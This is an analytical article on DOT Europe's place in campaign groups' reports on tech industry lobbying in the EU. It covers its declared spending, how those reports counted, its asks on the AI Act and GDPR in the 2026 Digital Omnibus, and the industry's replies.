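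In the Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*, campaign groups criticise the Commission's plans to reopen the AI Act and other digital laws as deregulation and an "unprecedented attack" on digital rights. The centre invited DOT Europe, several companies and other associations to respond to the groups' allegations about industry lobbying.

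In December 2025 DOT Europe secured a place in the drafting of another code, under Article 50 of the act, which includes rules on labelling AI-generated content.

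## Where the 2021 report "The Lobby Network" placed DOT Europe

DOT Europe's declared costs are small next to those of the companies that fund it. The best-known comparison is in *The Lobby Network*, which Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published in August 2021. Bank and colleagues added up the costs the digital industry declared in the EU register, which came to more than €97 million a year. DOT Europe declared €500,000 of that total, the joint second-highest amount among the trade associations.

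Corporate Europe Observatory, in Brussels, researches and campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. LobbyControl, in Cologne, does similar work on both Germany and the EU. LobbyControl is funded by membership fees and by donations from individuals and foundations, and in 2021 its supporters included the Schöpflin Stiftung, a German foundation. "The Lobby Network" gives no similar information about Corporate Europe Observatory's funding, which is odd because it calls on think tanks to disclose their funders. The group's entry in the EU Transparency Register (number 5353162366-85) should name its main funders, because non-commercial bodies have to list them.

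Neither group is neutral about the industry. Their recommendations include a ban on surveillance-based advertising and new powers to break up the largest platforms, both of which would hurt several of DOT Europe's members. But the lobbyists declared the spending figures themselves, so the groups' views could affect whom they counted and what they concluded, but not the amounts declared.

### How the authors counted

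"The Lobby Network" first filtered the EU Transparency Register in April 2021 for companies with an interest in the "digital economy and society", which gave 1,277 organisations. It then kept firms that provide hardware, software, telecoms or information services, and dropped most banks, investment firms and consultancies, along with publishers, broadcasters and postal companies.

Because the filter could miss companies, "The Lobby Network" checked its list against Forbes magazine's top 100 digital companies and the membership of the main trade associations, including DOT Europe. It added the associations' members, including those that had not registered. The report therefore counted DOT Europe as a lobby group and also used its membership as a source of names. An unregistered member raised the number of lobbying organisations but not the total spending, because it had declared no spending.

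"The Lobby Network" reports that 612 companies, groups and associations together spend over €97 million on lobbying, but that total doesn't include costs for all of them. Of the 612, 84 had no register entry and 18 had an entry without a cost figure. The report also leaves out the costs of 69 companies that work mainly in other sectors, such as Bayer. Depending on how far these categories overlap, the €97 million comes from between 441 and 510 organisations.

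"The Lobby Network" uses the lower end of each declared cost band, except in the lowest band, where it uses the midpoint. DOT Europe's €500,000 therefore means that it declared between €500,000 and €599,999. The report describes its total as conservative, and using the lower ends does make it so. The total may also count some membership fees twice, which would be a smaller error in the other direction. The ten associations in the report's ranking declared about €3.5 million between them, so double counting can have inflated the total by only a few per cent.

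Ten companies declared €32.75 million, about a third of the total. Google declared the most, at €5.75 million, followed by Facebook with €5.5 million, Microsoft with €5.25 million, Apple with €3.5 million, Huawei with €3 million and Amazon with €2.75 million. IBM, Intel, Qualcomm and Vodafone declared €1.75 million each. Three-quarters of the companies declared less than €200,000.

*The Lobby Network* also calls tech the EU's biggest lobbying sector, and Corporate Europe Observatory's press release, *Big Tech takes EU lobby spending to an all time high* (2021), goes further, saying the sum "dwarfs all other lobby spending by the private sector". The report's evidence is weaker than these claims because it compares only the ten biggest digital spenders with the top ten in chemicals (€17.75 million), finance (€12 million) and cars (€9.85 million), and has no totals for those sectors. The digital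 total also covers much more than internet platforms, including telecoms operators such as Telefónica and Orange.

### Joint second among the associations

DOT Europe appears in the report's three pages on trade associations and in its annex on method. The list below ranks the associations by the lower end of each one's band.

| Association | Declared EU lobbying costs |
|---|---|
| DigitalEurope | €1,250,000 |
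| DOT Europe | €500,000 |
| BSA – The Software Alliance | €500,000 |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) | €400,000 |
| IAB Europe (online advertising) | €300,000 |
| Bitkom (Germany) | €300,000 |
| Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) | €200,000 |
| EuroISPA (internet providers) | €25,000 |
| SPIR (Czech Republic) | €25,000 |
| BVDW (Germany) | €10,000 |

"The Lobby Network" says little else about DOT Europe. It lists some of DigitalEurope's members and gives its number of lobbyists (15), but includes neither members nor a lobbyist count for DOT Europe. It quotes or cites DigitalEurope, CCIA and IAB Europe on the laws then under negotiation, but not DOT Europe.

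In the text accompanying the ranking, Bank and colleagues name DigitalEurope, DOT Europe and EuroISPA as the largest associations at EU level by spending. DOT Europe's position is correct, but including EuroISPA is a mistake, because it declared only €25,000. They discuss BSA, CCIA and ITI separately, as international associations with headquarters in the United States, which would explain why those three are missing. It doesn't explain the absence of IAB Europe, a European body that declared twelve times as much as EuroISPA.

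DOT Europe's €500,000 lobbying budget was about 0.5 per cent of the industry's total and less than 9 per cent of what Google declared.

DOT Europe is also missing from the list of organisations that met the Commission most often about the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. "The Lobby Network" found 271 such meetings by searching the published high-level meetings since late 2019 for the two laws and related keywords. Google had nine, and the 15th organisation on the list had four, so DOT Europe had four at most. That fits the LobbyFacts record, which has only six high-level meetings for DOT Europe in 2020 and 2021 on any subject. Six companies on its 2024 member list (Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Spotify, Snap and TikTok) together had 35 meetings on the two laws. DigitalEurope, with five, was the only association of tech companies on the list.

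DOT Europe does not feature in the chapter on think tanks either. That chapter deals mostly with organisations whose links to large companies were hard to see, including the associations SME Connect and Allied for Startups, which claim to speak for small businesses and start-ups. DOT Europe would not have fitted well there, since it openly lobbies for large internet companies.

### Whether associations multiply their members' influence

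In "The Lobby Network", Bank and colleagues argue, as Silva and colleagues do, that trade associations give large companies extra voices. But the associations add little to these companies' lobbying spending. If all ten associations had worked only for Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft, they would have added about 15 per cent to the €22.75 million that those five declared. Bank and colleagues concede that the associations' spending does "not seem to be particularly high" beside that of the top ten companies, but they reply that the associations spend far more than the bottom 75 per cent of companies in the industry.

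That answer is ambiguous. If it compares one association with one company, it is true of DOT Europe, whose €500,000 was at least two and a half times what any company in that group declared, but not of EuroISPA or the two smallest associations. If it means that the associations together outspent hundreds of companies together, those companies would have had to declare an average of roughly €10,000 each, which seems unlikely when a quarter of all companies declared €200,000 or more. Either way, it is the wrong comparison for DOT Europe, because a small software firm's spending doesn't show how much an association adds to Google's influence.

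Spending may be the wrong measure, though, because it can cost little to have another group repeat a company's message. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by the Dutch research group SOMO, describes an "echo chamber" of associations, think tanks and consultancies that repeated the same message about the two digital laws, that regulation would damage innovation. *The Lobby Network* gives similar examples. CCIA, like Google and Apple, wanted regulators to apply the Digital Markets Act case by case, and the think tank ECIPE published a Google-funded study that put the cost of the new rules at about €85 billion.

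Neither publication gives an example of DOT Europe doing this on either law. Its members were divided on the Digital Markets Act. Bank and colleagues report that Spotify, a member, urged the Commission to aim the act at the big American platforms, several of which were also members.

The split also affects one of the report's most quoted findings, that three-quarters of the 271 meetings were with industry. "Industry" here includes newspaper and magazine publishers, and "The Lobby Network" says that media companies, hotels and small online retailers wanted strong rules. The figure shows how much more access businesses had than civil society groups, which had 52 meetings, but not what share of the meetings Big Tech had.

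"The Lobby Network" showed in 2021 that DOT Europe had a mid-sized lobbying budget in a large industry, and that its members also lobbied for themselves on a much larger scale. It did not show that DOT Europe's lobbying changed anything. More recent work by the groups behind the report comes closer to showing this, because it looks at what the association asked for.

### The spending updates

The two groups have repeated the count twice. In 2023 it came to €113 million, and in announcing it they warned that the lobbying threatened to "fatally water down" the AI Act (Corporate Europe Observatory, *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow*, 2023). By October 2025 the total had reached €151 million, up 55.6 per cent since 2021 (Stieffatre, *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*, Agence Europe, 2025).

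Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, reports that Meta had become the biggest spender at €10 million, while Microsoft and Apple declared €7 million each. DigitalEurope was also in the top ten, according to The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*. *The Lobby Network* restricted its 2021 top ten to companies, so DigitalEurope could not have appeared in it.

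Some of the growth comes from a longer list of lobbyists. TechCentral.ie's *Wave of lobbying threatens years of progress in pro-consumer regulation* (2025) reports a count of 733 organisations, up from 612 in 2021. Spending per organisation rose by about 30 per cent, a little over half the increase in total spending. This comparison is rough because the 612 included companies with no declared costs. Stieffatre notes that new arrivals in Brussels, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI, account for part of the change.

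DOT Europe's lobbying spending seems to have grown roughly in step with the industry's. The band it declared for 2023, €700,000 to €799,999, is two above the one in the 2021 report. The actual increase could be between 17 and 60 per cent. Comparing the lower ends of the bands, as the campaign groups do, gives 40 per cent. The lower end of the 2023 band equals 0.6 per cent of the industry total from 2023 and just under 0.5 per cent of the total from 2025.

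Since February 2025 the groups have published a yearly ranking of the biggest business lobbyists in all sectors. A company or association must declare at least €1 million to be included, so DOT Europe would have to declare at least a quarter more than its 2023 costs to qualify. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) has 173 entries with combined declared spending of €381.75 million. Tech leads with €73 million and finance follows with €66.75 million, a smaller gap than the 2021 press release described.

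The groups believe that many businesses declare too little. They said in The Brussels Times' *Large companies spent over €380 million on EU lobbying in 2025* (2026) that the figures are probably only "the tip of the iceberg". They are clearly right that the ranking misses a lot of declared spending, because it leaves out everyone below €1 million. It is less certain that there is also a lot of undeclared spending.

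After the first ranking, the groups complained to the register's secretariat about entries that looked too high or too low. The secretariat found that nine business lobbies had substantially under-reported, among them Nestlé, which added €850,000. Those additions came to only €2.45 million, while reductions and deleted entries came to about €45.3 million, or 95 per cent of all the changes, so the known errors had mostly made lobbying look bigger than it was. This comparison makes the register look somewhat better than it is, because an obscure company that picks the wrong band can overstate its costs by millions, and such mistakes are easy to spot.

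LobbyControl also reports a suspicion that trade associations declare only a fraction of what they spend on influencing the EU. It cites CropLife Europe, the pesticide makers' association, which says that most of its budget goes to other activities. The suspicion doesn't fit DOT Europe, whose declared costs are close to its entire income from members.

### Naming DOT Europe in 2026

DOT Europe is too small for the 2026 ranking, but the accompanying text names it among the associations whose demands the Commission's Digital Omnibus "closely mirrors". This November 2025 package would change the AI Act, the GDPR and other digital laws together. The evidence is in Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (January 2026), which compares the Commission's proposed wording with what companies and associations had asked for and quotes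 DOT Europe twice.

The better match concerns the AI Act's public database of high-risk systems. A company whose system falls in a high-risk field can decide for itself that the system poses no significant risk, but must still register it. DOT Europe asked the Commission to drop this duty for companies that give concrete reasons for their decision, and the Commission proposed deleting the paragraph that contains the duty.

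Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl say the proposal is "completely in line" with the positions of both DOT Europe and DigitalEurope. This is true of DOT Europe, but DigitalEurope had asked for an end to all mandatory registration and to the databases, and did not get it. The campaigners raise a serious objection to the change: without the register, outsiders could not easily identify or challenge companies that had exempted themselves.

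The other quotation comes from a letter to the Danish government about Article 9 of the GDPR, which restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health. DOT Europe argued that AI models need such data for "accuracy, fairness, and cultural relevance". The Commission's proposal is looser than current law but does not go that far. Developers would have to try to keep sensitive data out of their training material and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they could leave the data in as long as they stopped the model from revealing it. DOT Europe's argument about fairness better fits another proposal, which would let developers of any AI system use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. On that proposal, the campaigners quote Google and ITI instead.

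A match of this kind shows that the association got something it wanted, but not that its lobbying was the reason, since many others were asking for similar changes. The campaigners recognise this problem in at least one case, the rules on automated decisions, where they conclude that insurers' lobbying mattered more than Big Tech's. They do not try to separate DOT Europe's influence from that of its members or of DigitalEurope. Still, the comparison is much better evidence than a spending total. It also uncovered the letter to Denmark, which the EU register would not show.

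In February, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) published *Addicted to the algorithm*, on the planned Digital Fairness Act. It accuses tech companies of campaigning to block or weaken measures against addictive design in social media, as The Brussels Times' *US tech giants pressuring EU to keep us addicted to social media* reported. It names ten associations, including DOT Europe, and six companies that were all on DOT Europe's member list in 2024: Apple, Google, Meta, Snap, Spotify and TikTok.

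### The industry's replies

The Business and Human Rights Centre invited responses to both the January analysis and the February report. Nine of the 16 companies and associations named in the February report replied, including Apple, Snap, TikTok and DigitalEurope, and all nine rejected its claims. CCIA declined to comment, and Google, Meta and Spotify did not respond.

The European Tech Alliance (2026) argued that the EU already has the legal tools to address the concerns behind the Digital Fairness Act, and listed nine existing laws, from consumer directives to the Digital Services Act. On this view, the problem is uneven enforcement, which another law would not fix. The argument is reasonable where an existing rule already covers the practice, but weaker for addictive design if, as the campaigners believe, current rules leave much of it untouched. DigitalEurope (2026) welcomed the chance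 to "clarify its positions" on both publications.

In an exchange over SOMO's work, ITIF, an American think tank that receives money from several large tech companies, called the idea that funding determines its conclusions "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense". SOMO replied that a funded organisation may sincerely believe its analysis, but that companies choose to fund it because the analysis generally suits them. This dispute applies less to DOT Europe, because its members pay it to represent them.

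DOT Europe answered neither invitation, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Dot Europe did not respond*. The invitations came soon after Ben Brake took over as director general, and an association that works by consensus may be slow to agree on a public reply, so its silence is not an admission. But DigitalEurope also speaks for many companies, and it answered. DOT Europe had already set out its doubts about the Digital Fairness Act elsewhere, so a short statement should not have been hard to write.
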